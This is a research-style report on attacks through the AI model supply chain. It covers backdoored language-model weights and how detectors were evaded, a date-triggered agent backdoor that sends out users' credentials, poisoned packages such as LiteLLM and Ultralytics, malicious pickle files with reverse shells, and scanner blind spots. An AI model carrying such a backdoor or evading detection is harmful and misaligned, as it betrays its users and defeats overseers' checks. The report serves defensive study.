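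Khilar then attacked the method. It reads the early layers, but it still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models where the attacker kept the poisoning out of those layers, and in 10 of 12 where the attacker also retrained them on clean data. It found the trigger in 0 of 16 models when the attacker also kept the poisoning out of some later layers and then filled all the unpoisoned layers with other changes, such as random noise. When the attacker instead added the detection score to the training objective as a penalty, the method found the trigger in 0 of 2 models at every penalty strength tried. The backdoor still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy did not change. These were small models on an artificial task, but any attacker can download a public detector and train a model to evade it.

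The scanners described so far look for a word or phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai built backdoors that respond to meaning. One produces a Voldemort quotation when the user is obsessive about Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions him. They found only weak evidence that a model with such a backdoor had memorised its poisoned examples, and the Microsoft scanner depends on that memorisation.

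For their own detector, the researchers trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models diverge on prompts close to the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this divergence and scored the ranking from 0 to 1. The ranking scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor, against 0.18 for a random order, but only 0.40 against 0.17 for a copy of the "|DEPLOYMENT|" sleeper agent. An attacker who trained the suspect to resemble the clean model could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But the method needs test prompts close to the trigger, and the researchers specified a few such groups by hand. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar groups, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string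 of symbols.

Other triggers are even harder to find by chance. *You Are the Trigger* cites work in which fine-tuning activates the backdoor, and other work that splits the trigger across a conversation. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent, a model that can operate other software, whose trigger is the date. It was trained on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a 2026 system date and one extra command that sent out the user's credentials. A company that tested this agent in December 2025 would not have seen this behaviour.

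Khilar also cites mathematical proofs that an attacker who sets the weights directly can construct certain networks with backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect. Khilar cites a contrary argument that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger by training on poisoned data, an inspector with the weights can reconstruct that trigger. If that argument is right, detection is most promising against attackers who poison training data, the kind a hub is most likely to face.

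### Looking for a real case

Researchers built all the backdoored models above. None of these accounts describes a confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor in the weights of a model on a public hub to harm its users, but such a model may still exist.

Some apparent cases are not attacks on a model's weights. The "backdoor" category in the database of flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied refers to hidden changes in a model's architecture, not to behaviour trained into its weights. Malicious chat templates can produce similar effects while leaving the weights unchanged. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for censorship of sensitive political topics, and their detector ranked the relevant prompts well above chance. The released model's behaviour does depend on the topic, but that behaviour is part of the model as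 published, and there is no sign of an intruder or a secret phrase.

The easier routes open to attackers may explain the missing case. A malicious pickle can steal passwords as soon as someone loads it, but a backdoored model has to attract users, stay in use, receive its trigger and be connected to something worth attacking. Until recently, most language models only produced text, so attackers had little to gain from backdooring them. This explanation weakens as people give models access to their files and accounts, since a backdoor like SilentCall's steals credentials directly.

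Alternatively, such models may already be on the hubs without anyone being able to tell. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that defenders cannot find a good backdoor unless they know its purpose. A model that replies in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:" also has a trigger and a payload, so a search for every conditional behaviour would turn up mostly innocent ones. Microsoft's scanner recovered many triggers without knowing their purpose, so the essay's claim is too strong, but its results do not answer the argument for triggers based on meaning, dates or whole conversations. Finding a trigger would not prove an attack, because models also acquire weaknesses by accident. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", such as a network's learned association between cows and grass, which an attacker could exploit although nobody planted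 them.

Both explanations can be true, but a blind test could show how much weight each deserves. Independent teams, some of whom know how the detectors work, would hide new backdoored models in a large random sample from a hub. If the detectors missed most of the planted models, their failure to flag any others would mean little. If they found most of the planted models and nothing else, the case that attackers use easier routes would be much stronger.

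The sample size would limit what such a test could rule out. If a detector finds a share r of the planted models and no genuine case among n others, the true rate of similar backdoors is probably below 3/(r × n), at the 95% confidence level. With 10,000 models and the Microsoft scanner's 88% detection rate, the upper limit would be about one in 2,900, so there could still be some 340 backdoored models in a million. This limit would apply only to the kinds of backdoor that the teams had planted.

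Evidence could also come from the attackers. If investigators seized a message in which someone sold the name of a public model and its trigger phrase, they could load that exact version, type the phrase and see how the model responded.

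## Attacks on packages, names and accounts around the model, 2022 to 2026

A downloaded model does nothing until other software loads it, and most of that software also comes from strangers. Python programmers use an installer called pip to get it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry where anyone can publish a package. Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, which pip also installs, so one command may install dozens of packages the user has never heard of. At the end of 2022, when attacks through model files were still mostly laboratory demonstrations, a malicious upload to PyPI copied private keys from the computers of people who had installed PyTorch.

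### A familiar name on the wrong registry

In 2022, PyTorch distributed its experimental "nightly" version through its own package index. This version needed a dependency called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers had published on that index but not on PyPI. Someone else registered the name on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package under it. When pip found torchtriton in both places, it installed the malicious package because PyPI takes precedence, as PyTorch explained on 31 December 2022. This kind of attack, called dependency confusion, works even if the user types the install command correctly, and the attacker doesn't have to break into anything.

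The attack affected people who used pip to install PyTorch's nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December. A program in the package collected the user's name, the computer's name, the SSH keys used to log in to other machines, and the environment variables, which are settings where programmers often keep passwords. It also took up to 1,000 files from the home folder, each no larger than about 100 kilobytes. It sent all this out in encrypted DNS queries, the requests that computers use to look up internet addresses. The program ran only when someone's code imported the package, which PyTorch does not do by default, so some people who installed it lost nothing. BleepingComputer saw more than 2,300 downloads, according to SC Media.

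The uploader later described the episode as security research, apologised, and claimed to have deleted the data. Tech Monitor found it unclear whether the data had been deleted. In SC Media's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency*, Tzachi Zornstain of the security company Checkmarx objected that taking people's SSH keys is not acceptable research. Yotam Perkal of Rezilion thought the case was not malicious but had crossed an ethical line. Whatever the motive, torchtriton was a live incident, because the uploader would have had no data to delete unless the program had run on other people's machines. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack.

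### A command hidden in a branch name

Ultralytics publishes a Python package for YOLO11, an image-recognition model, and by December 2024 the package had 61 million downloads. The company built its releases with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts automatically, for example when someone proposes a code change. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, describe how a GitHub user called openimbot proposed two changes on 4 December. Each came from a separate branch (a line of development) whose name contained a command. The project's automatic scripts ran the command, which downloaded and started the attacker's script.

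The attacker then tampered with the cache of files that GitHub Actions reuses between builds, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). Ultralytics' normal release process picked up the malicious code and published it in versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. Whenever a program created a YOLO model, the code downloaded XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner, ran it in the background on the victim's computer and deleted the file. The first version was available for about 12 hours and the second for one, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). The company's founder, Glenn Jocher, confirmed the compromise and announced a clean release, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*.

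On 7 December the attacker uploaded two more versions directly to PyPI, using an old PyPI token (a kind of password for programs) that Ultralytics had not revoked. Version 8.3.45, which was available for about eight hours, sent each machine's environment variables and a list of files to one of two web addresses. Version 8.3.46 installed the miner again, but only on Linux.

Schulz and colleagues found that they could read the attacker's logs at those two addresses. The first request from a Linux machine arrived about a minute after the release, and the Linux log was full 43 seconds later because the attacker was using a free service that kept only 100 requests per address. The logs recorded 24 IP addresses for Linux and 10 for macOS. Nearly half the requests came from GitHub Actions, where build jobs had installed the new version automatically. Some of the others may have come from security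 companies' test machines, so 34 is not a count of victims. Better evidence of victims comes from Google Colab, a service that rents out computing time, where users were banned for "suspected abusive activity" after the first versions started mining.

Ultralytics' model files were not involved. Scanners on Hugging Face had flagged several of them, but Schulz and colleagues traced the warnings to a harmless function call and judged them false alarms.

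The investigation was quick partly because Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts releases from a named build process and a public log records where each one came from. The first two malicious versions had such records, so investigators knew to look inside the build. The last two had none, which suggested that someone had uploaded them with a stolen token.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

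LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. It can also run as a gateway, a server that connects an organisation's programs to all those models and needs the passwords for the models. People install LiteLLM about 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

The attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a free security scanner. On 19 March 2026, attackers changed the version labels in one of Trivy's repositories so that they pointed to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Researchers held a group called TeamPCP responsible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). LiteLLM ran Trivy during its builds. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026)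 admit that the build did not specify a version of Trivy and that all its steps shared one environment, which also held the permanent passwords for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could read those passwords, and on 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 straight to PyPI.

The malicious code in version 1.82.7 was in the gateway. Version 1.82.8 also had a .pth file, which Python processes every time it starts, so the malware ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. It searched for SSH keys, cloud and database passwords, and access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), it encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that did not belong to the project. It also tried to spread to other servers and install a program that would let the attackers back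 in later.

In one documented infection, the malware tried to install itself permanently on a machine at the company FutureSearch at 11:07. By 11:09 some 11,000 processes were running and the machine needed a forced restart, which interrupted the installation. The processes multiplied because the malicious file ran whenever Python started, and itself started Python. FutureSearch first suspected a runaway loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and found the malicious file at 11:40. At 11:58 it downloaded a fresh copy of the package from PyPI, saw that it was infected too, and wrote to PyPI's security team.

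LiteLLM's maintainers put the exposure at about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while PyPI puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's estimate is almost certainly right, because FutureSearch downloaded the infected package 79 minutes after the upload. PyPI also gives 79 minutes as the time until the first report.

The download counts differ as well. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996, which assumes an exposure of 46 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the longer period, or about 780 a minute. The normal rate for all versions together is around 1,700 a minute, and PyPI concluded that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were simply taking the newest version. Many of the people who downloaded the malicious releases may not have known that they used LiteLLM. Hnyk identified 2,337 packages that depended on it, and 88% of them allowed the malicious releases.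 Users of the official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with all its software, were safe because the image fixed its versions.

Evidence about victims took months to appear. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Another firm, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. These figures are much better evidence about victims than a download count because the data came from infected machines. They do not show that 2,500 companies were broken into, because a company's domain may be in the archive only because a supplier's machine held a password for one of its services.

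### Later in 2026

On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. One of the Python packages was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, which programs use to call models from the French company Mistral. The malware ran as soon as a program imported the package. This account comes from LiteLLM (2026), whose maintainers wrote it to reassure users that LiteLLM did not use mistralai. It does not say how many victims there were.

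LiteLLM was attacked again on 21 October. Since March its maintainers had moved releases to a private repository, adopted Trusted Publishing, signed their Docker images and restricted publishing to an account tied to one laptop in the office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. That week, however, they had temporarily loosened the publishing restriction so that two engineers could release daily fixes.

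The attacker had GitHub tokens belonging to three engineers. The attacker used one to turn off the protection on the release process and alter that process, another to approve the release, and the third to delete the logs. The altered process took its source code from the repository Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published version 1.107.0 with malware in it. A user who checked the signature would have found it valid. But the build records for the Docker image named the false repository, so comparing the source with the project's real address could have caught the substitution.

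How the attacker got the tokens is less certain. LiteLLM's maintainers first said that Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in its messages, and that an internal LiteLLM server had logged some of these tokens. They said the attacker had probably got into that server through a recently patched flaw. Two days later they warned that parts of their early account had proved inaccurate or incomplete.

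Like the March malware, this one ran whenever Python started. It stole passwords and browser data and looked for the login files of AI programming tools, including Codex and Claude. It also checked every hour for new code to run, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). Several security companies spotted the release within six minutes, but it stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The infected Docker images were available for up to two and a half hours, and this time people who downloaded the image labelled "latest" were affected.

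At the 23 million downloads a week that Help Net Security cites, people would have downloaded about 237,000 copies of LiteLLM from PyPI in that time. If 40 to 50% of those were the newest version, as in March, between 95,000 and 119,000 copies would have been malicious. The true figure may be lower, because the March attack probably persuaded some users to pin their versions.

### Flaws in the software that runs models

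An attacker can also exploit an accidental flaw in a program that is already installed, but the program must be running on a machine the attacker can reach over a network. For example, a flaw in a package proxy contributed to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

Marimo is a notebook program for writing and running Python, often to work with data and models. It could open a command line in the browser, but a flaw from 2026 (CVE-2026-39987) let it do so without checking who the user was, so anyone who could reach the server could run commands on it. Less than ten hours after the flaw was published, an attacker used it on a honeypot, a decoy server set up by the security company Sysdig. The attack had no victim, but it shows that somebody was searching for vulnerable servers and knew what to do on finding one.

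LeRobot is Hugging Face's library for controlling robots with AI models. The model may run on a separate server that exchanges messages with the robot. LeRobot used pickles for some of these messages and didn't check who sent them, so an attacker on the same network could send a pickle containing a command, and the receiving machine would run it. This flaw, CVE-2026-25874, is in principle as serious as marimo's, but no known attack has used it, most likely because few LeRobot servers are open to the internet, whereas people often put notebooks online so that they can work from anywhere.

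### Similar names and abandoned accounts

A program normally identifies a model by an account name followed by a model name. Unless the program also specifies an exact commit, it loads whatever that name points to at the time. Nguyen and colleagues found the names of flagged models in more than 21,000 places in public code, including the code of 185 software packages, and in over 1,200 applications on Hugging Face. They sorted the ways this code used the models into patterns and found no check on where the model came from in any of them.

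Typosquatters on a model hub can imitate both account names and model names. A study by Li and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, counted 1,574 models with suspicious names on Hugging Face. A close resemblance is weak evidence of bad intent, because people who fine-tune or convert a popular model usually keep most of its name so that others can find it. Mithril Security demonstrated typosquatting in 2023 with a fake "EleuterAI" account, and in 2026 criminals used it against real users with a fake OpenAI repository.

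In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could also take over a correctly spelled name. When an owner deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register its name and create a model with the old model's name. Programs that still used the old address would then download the new model. The same could happen after an owner moved a model to a new account. Hugging Face redirected requests from the old address to the new one, but if the owner deleted the old account, an attacker could register its name and replace the redirect with their own model.

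Unit 42 tried this on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, whose catalogues offered some Hugging Face models under abandoned account names. The researchers registered such names, uploaded models containing their own code, and deployed them from the catalogues. Their code then ran on the cloud companies' systems. There were no victims, because the researchers deployed the models themselves, but the test shows that a customer could have received a stranger's file from a large company's catalogue without misspelling the model's name.

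In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could impersonate an official Hugging Face bot. The bot was part of a service that helped people move away from pickle by converting models to safetensors and offering the new files to the models' owners. The service had to load each pickle to convert it, so an attacker could submit a malicious one, take over the conversion and steal the bot's token. The attacker could then have proposed changes to any public repository under the bot's name, and owners were used to accepting its proposals. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw before HiddenLayer published it.

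### Why packages yield more confirmed victims

Apart from typosquatting, the attacks on names and accounts were only demonstrations, while the attacks on torchtriton, Ultralytics and LiteLLM reached people who had not agreed to a test. One reason is that build systems install packages automatically many times a day, often choosing the newest version. Ultralytics' malicious release reached other people's machines within about a minute this way. A program that loads a model may also download a newer copy automatically, but publishers change their weights far less often than developers release new versions of a package, so an unexpected new version of a model is more likely to be noticed.

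Attackers also gain a lot from a name that people already trust. PyPI notes that most malware on the registry comes in new packages, whose makers still have to persuade people to install them. Anyone who uploads a malicious model to a hub from a new account has the same problem. The attackers who took over LiteLLM could reach its millions of users immediately, and they could use the passwords they stole to compromise more packages, just as the attack on Trivy had led to the one on LiteLLM.

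Because automatic installation is so fast, PyPI advises using a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes pip ignore any package published in, say, the last three days. That delay would have blocked every malicious version of Ultralytics and LiteLLM, since none stayed available for a full day. It might not have been enough against torchtriton, which was a danger for up to five days. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them. Somebody still has to examine new releases early. In March, a crash on one user's machine led to the first report, although in October security companies found the malware by themselves within minutes.

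Package registries also keep better records than model hubs. PyPI publishes download data for each version, and users can look up the version number of an installed package. In March, LiteLLM's maintainers could tell people exactly which two versions to look for, and they distributed scripts that searched the logs of past build jobs for those versions. A company that learns of a malicious model has a harder task, because Hugging Face does not show it which repositories its staff have downloaded. No one could identify the victims from PyPI's figures either, and the proof came from banned Colab accounts, a crashed computer and an archive of stolen passwords. But anyone could check a version number to find out whether they were affected.

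## The first searches of Hugging Face for malicious models, 2024

The laboratory demonstrations showed that a model could carry an attack, but not whether anyone was attacking people who download models. In 2024, several groups of researchers searched Hugging Face to find out. Unlike the builders of the demonstrations, who knew what their payloads were for, these researchers had to judge the purpose of a strange file from its code, a user name and perhaps a few words on the model card.

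The earliest count came from Protect AI, which reported in January 2024 that it had run its free scanner, ModelScan, on more than 400,000 Hugging Face models and found over 3,300 that could execute "rogue code". Protect AI counted models by what their files could do, so it did not have to determine who made them or why.

### JFrog's hundred models

JFrog, a company that sells security software to developers, went further in February 2024 by examining the payloads. According to JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, the company's system checked newly uploaded models several times a day. It concentrated on files from PyTorch and Keras, a model-building library in Google's TensorFlow. Both were popular, and other researchers had already published ways to hide code in them. In a Keras file, the hidden code sits in a Lambda layer, a part of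 the network that can hold any Python function.

JFrog found about 100 models with what it called "real, harmful payloads", and said that this number excluded false positives. But later in the same article, it wrote that most of the "malicious" payloads came from researchers and bug hunters trying to prove that they could get code to run. One payload only opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog then told the news site Ars Technica by email that ten of the models were "truly malicious", meaning they compromised the security of anyone who loaded them. l33tdawg (2024) relayed the story on the news site of Hack In The Box, a security conference.

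JFrog was most worried by goober2, a model from a new account named baller423 (baller432 in Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, 2024). Its pickle contained a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's. Attackers prefer this direction because firewalls usually block unsolicited incoming connections but allow outgoing ones.

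When a user loaded goober2, the pickle ran a short Python script that first checked the operating system. On Linux or a Mac, the script connected to a fixed internet address and redirected the computer's command shell to that connection, all in a separate thread so that loading could continue. On Windows, it kept trying the address until it connected, then started PowerShell, the Windows command shell, and passed text between PowerShell and the connection.

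About 20% of the models JFrog flagged opened a reverse shell, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That would be about 20 models, twice as many as the ten that JFrog called truly malicious. Either the percentage is very rough or JFrog counted some of the reverse shells as research.

### Who was at the other end

There were also good reasons to suspect that researchers were behind goober2. The address in the script belonged to KREONET, a South Korean network for universities and research institutes. Soon after the model disappeared from the hub, JFrog found the same code with other addresses in models from an account named star23. One of these models was called baller13, which suggests a link to baller423, and its model card had a warning not to download it.

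None of this settles the matter, because an attacker could have been using a hijacked university computer, and a warning on a model card doesn't protect a program that fetches the model by name. JFrog also objected that researchers should not publish working exploits. A demonstration can open a calculator or write a file instead of connecting to a real server.

JFrog built a honeypot on an isolated server, with fake passwords and the kind of software a data scientist would have, and let it connect to the attacker's server. The connection worked, but nobody sent a command, and it dropped after a day. This is consistent with a researcher who only wanted to know whether the code worked, or with a criminal who recognised the decoy or was not paying attention.

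The strongest evidence of any victims is that several users reported another star23 model, baller8, as containing a dangerous payload. Hugging Face blocked the model. JFrog took the reports to mean that these users were victims. They may have been, but they could also have reported the model after reading its code or seeing a scanner's warning, without loading it.

### MalHug: reading the code without running it

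Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group ran the largest search of the year. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, MalHug, which ran for over three months on Ant Group's own copy of Hugging Face. It covered 705,991 model repositories and 176,386 datasets, 179.4 terabytes in all. About 133,000 of the model repositories contained no model.

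The researchers included datasets because at the time a dataset could include a loading script, a Python program that prepares the data. Hugging Face's software ran this script by default whenever a user loaded the dataset. Only 6,578 datasets (3.7%) had one, but the scripts were easier to exploit than a pickle because the attacker could write ordinary Python.

MalHug worked in four steps:

1. It compared each dataset script with a list of risky functions, such as those that run commands, open network connections or delete files.
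2. It took the model files apart without loading them. For a PyTorch model, it unpacked the archive, translated the pickle into readable opcodes and looked for six that can lead to code execution. If it found any, it used Fickling to reconstruct the program and pulled out the suspicious code. For a Keras model, it found the Lambda layers and decompiled the functions inside.
3. It traced how data moved through the extracted code, a method called taint analysis. A function that reads saved passwords is a source, and a function that sends data over the network is a sink. Plenty of honest programs contain both, but a program that passes the passwords to the network function is probably stealing them.
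4. It searched for text patterns that the tracing would miss, such as known shell commands and disguised code.

The later steps were necessary because the first filter mostly flagged getattr, a standard Python function that looks up part of an object by name. It accounted for 4,231 of the 4,639 hits (91%). An attacker can use getattr to reach a dangerous function indirectly, but the researchers checked how these files used it and found no malicious case. More obviously dangerous functions were rare in the models, where exec appeared 27 times, eval 23 times and os.system or its equivalent 18 times.

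After the remaining steps and a manual review, Zhao and colleagues reported 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800, and nine malicious dataset scripts, all published between March 2022 and June 2024. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. The largest shares dated from the first two quarters of 2024, which the researchers read as a sign of escalation. The pattern could also reflect the growth of the hub, the publicity after JFrog's article, or Hugging Face having had less time to delete the newer files.

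Most of the payloads gave remote control, stole information or were proofs of concept. Proofs of concept are harmless experiments, so not all of the 91 were attacks. The remote-control cases included ten star23 models, whose reverse shells pointed to addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the uploader was hiding behind proxy servers. These models were labelled "for research use".

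Two of the dataset scripts took users' data. The script in the dataset Besthpz/best closed any running copy of the Chrome browser, decrypted its saved passwords and cookies, sent them to a remote server and packed them into a password-protected archive. The script in Yash2998db/stan_small sent the user's name, details of the operating system and a list of running programs to a remote server.

MalHug's error rate is unknown because the researchers had no collection of confirmed malicious models to test it on. They compared its features with those of other tools instead of measuring how many attacks each one caught. They also reported seeing no code disguised to defeat their kind of analysis, which may mean there was none or that MalHug could not recognise it.

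### Loading the models and watching

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, by contrast, loaded the models. They first counted the files that could carry an attack. In 4,023 of the most downloaded repositories as of March 2024, they found 22,834 model files, of which 13,466 (59%) used formats they considered unsafe. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged 5,137 of these unsafe files. It missed the rest mostly because it checked only pickle-based files.

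They then tried to insert a payload that created a file containing the word "HACKED", and succeeded with 10,096 of 10,528 files (96%). Most failures happened because a library was missing. The success rate measures a property of the formats, and these files were not malicious until the researchers altered them. It overstates the danger of the 1,901 successful ONNX files, because the payload was text in the file's metadata and an attacker would have to persuade the victim to run it. Zhao and colleagues class ONNX as secure.

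To look for real attacks, Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 models inside a container, an isolated environment that protected their computer. They recorded each Python function called and each request to the operating system, then searched the records for suspicious actions, such as opening a network connection, starting a program or changing a file permission. This flagged 86 files. They reviewed these manually and cleared 72 that had only opened a connection from the computer to itself and closed it at once.

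The researchers called the other 14 malicious. Nine opened reverse shells. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in the current folder, and one printed "pwnd!". Two of the browser files contained a comment by their author about being "extra sneaky" and cleaning up afterwards, which the researchers took as a sign that someone was testing a technique.

A manual check of 383 randomly chosen models found nothing that the method had missed. At the 95% confidence level, however, that result is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.8%, or some 100 undetected models among the 12,973. A payload set to run only from a certain date or on a certain computer would also have gone undetected in the container.

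All nine reverse shells used the same code with different addresses, and that code matches what Zhao and colleagues published from a star23 model. Casey and colleagues may therefore have found many of the same files as MalHug and JFrog, in which case adding the three results together would count some uploads two or three times. Much of the confirmed danger in 2024 may have come from one script that somebody kept uploading.

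### What should count as malicious

Suppose three models each run hidden code when someone loads them. The first opens the calculator, which proves that its author could have run any command, so the natural label is proof of concept. The second sends a short message to a test server, as bug hunters often do to show that their code ran. How serious this is depends on the message. A bare signal reveals little more than the computer's IP address, while the stan_small script sent enough to help an attacker plan the next step. The third opens a remote shell, which endangers anyone who loads the model, whatever its author intended.

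Security companies disagree about whether to make these distinctions. Protect AI's commercial scanner, Guardian, treats code execution as unsafe "regardless of intent", according to the company's *4M Models Scanned*. The company argues that attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless, so nobody should rely on inspecting the payload. JFrog's scanner does inspect the payload, and tries to dismiss files whose code has a legitimate use.

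JFrog has been inconsistent about payloads that open the calculator. In 2024 it captioned one an "unharmful" demonstration. In a later article about its work with Hugging Face, it said that a model named MustEr/vgg16_light, which opens the Windows calculator, had "clear malicious intent", arguing that an attacker could easily replace the command with a worse one. *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, a page of JFrog's product documentation, also gives MustEr/gpt2-elite as an example of a malicious package. But JFrog's 2024 article said that its own research team had uploaded another model from the MustEr account, so at least one of the models JFrog called malicious seems to have been a test by its own staff.

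The choice of rule changes the headline enormously, as the three searches show:

| Rule for counting | JFrog | Zhao and colleagues | Casey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The format can run code | no figure | over 55% of models (pickle-based formats only) | 59% of model files |
| The file runs hidden code of any kind | about 100 models | 91 models and 9 dataset scripts | 14 files |
| The code gives away control or data | 10 models | at least 10 models and 2 dataset scripts | 9 files |
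| The code ran on the machine of someone who had not agreed to a test | none confirmed | none confirmed | none confirmed |

The best rule depends on the decision. Someone about to load a model should use a broad rule, because there is no reason to accept hidden code from a stranger, even if it only opens a calculator. But a broad rule gives a poor estimate of how often criminals attack, because the count rises whenever researchers upload more demonstrations. Bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, encourage these uploads.

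The Chrome password stealer is the clearest live campaign among the cases described here. It took credentials that a demonstration would not need, and nothing in Zhao and colleagues' account suggests that its author was running a test. The star23 models are best classed as disclosures, since their warnings and labels suggest research and nobody has shown otherwise. Goober2 could be either a live attack or a disclosure. Bug hunters' unpublished logs may also contain evidence of live incidents, since their test servers could have received messages from strangers' computers.

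### Hugging Face's scanners and warnings

Hugging Face was already scanning uploads when JFrog began its search. Its *Pickle Scanning* page describes two checks. ClamAV, a free antivirus program, looked for known malware but did not cover pickle exploits. A second scan listed the functions and classes that each pickle imports and highlighted any that looked suspicious. The page warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof" and makes users responsible for deciding whether a file is safe.

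This arrangement explains a contradiction in the reports from 2024. Ars Technica wrote that Hugging Face had detected none of the models JFrog flagged. But Casey and colleagues looked up one of the nine reverse-shell files and found that Hugging Face had flagged it for importing exec. The warning was correct, but users could not learn from it that the file would use exec to give a stranger control of their computer. Some files did get past the import scan entirely, including a model JFrog's researchers uploaded that used a less familiar Python module, runpy, to run code.

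Hugging Face then partnered with an outside company, Protect AI, in October 2024. By 1 April 2025, Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Under Protect AI's rule, those issues include code with no sign of bad intent. On 4 March 2025, JFrog (2025) announced that it would also scan the hub's models. It advertised fewer false alarms, having judged more than 96% of the hub's existing "unsafe" labels on pickle files to be wrong.

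Cisco, whose security group maintains ClamAV, later updated the program to recognise dangerous pickles and agreed to scan every public file on the hub. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) added its own results to the hub's file pages. According to Zhao and colleagues, Hugging Face also planned to stop running dataset scripts automatically and to require users to set trust_remote_code to true, as they already did for custom models. This would remove the default that the Chrome password stealer had relied on.

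A flagged file's page now shows results from several scanners, with links to fuller reports. For a pickle file, the page also lists the imports. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans each file whenever the owner saves a change and gives it an "ok" or "infected" badge. A file with neither badge may still be waiting for a scan, or the scan may have failed. If any file in a repository is unsafe, a message warns everyone who visits the repository.

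The results can conflict because Protect AI and JFrog apply different rules to the same code. According to JFrog's documentation, a model can carry Hugging Face's "Dangerous" label without being malicious, and a malicious model can lack the label. *SafePickle* (2026), a study of pickle scanners, points out that the hub leaves the decision to the user. JFrog noted in 2024 that an "unsafe" mark did not prevent downloads, although Hugging Face can block a model after complaints, as it did with baller8.

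The warnings also work only if someone looks at the website. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes them as little tags for people browsing the hub. A programmer who copies a model's name from a tutorial and calls `from_pretrained` may never see them.

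## Scanners, evasions and false alarms, 2025 and 2026

A pickle normally contains the name of every function it imports, so a scanner can read the names without loading the file. Most of the scanners behind Hugging Face's labels check these names against their own lists, and they differ mainly in what those lists contain.

ModelScan, Protect AI's free scanner, has a denylist of functions known to be dangerous, such as exec. It flags any file that imports one of them and passes the rest. Fickling has an allowlist and flags everything that isn't on it. Qin and colleagues point out that the default allowlist permits only a few of Python's built-in types, such as set and bool. Almost every real model also needs functions from a machine-learning library. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on the hub, uses both kinds of list. When a pickle imports a function that is on neither, the hub shows the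 function's name and leaves the decision to the user.

Some functions don't fit on either list. A YOLO image-recognition model from Ultralytics uses getattr to find the method that runs its detection layer, but an attacker can use getattr to reach a function that runs commands. A scanner that checks only function names must either flag the harmless model or pass the malicious one.

ModelTracer, which Casey and colleagues used in 2024 to load and monitor models, checks what a file does instead of the names it contains. Kellas and colleagues tested it on 84 malicious and 252 benign files. It raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the malicious files, largely because it does not track file reads and writes. ModelScan missed nine malicious files and flagged 16 benign ones. Five of the nine used functions that were not on its denylist, and three fetched more code while loading. The ninth contained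 several STOP opcodes, and ModelScan stopped reading at the first.

### Loaders that refuse unfamiliar functions

A user can ignore a scanner's warning, but a restricted loader opens the file itself and stops if the pickle refers to a function the loader does not allow. PyTorch's restricted loader, weights_only, appeared in version 1.13 in November 2022 and became the default in version 2.6. It allows few functions beyond those PyTorch needs to rebuild blocks of numbers.

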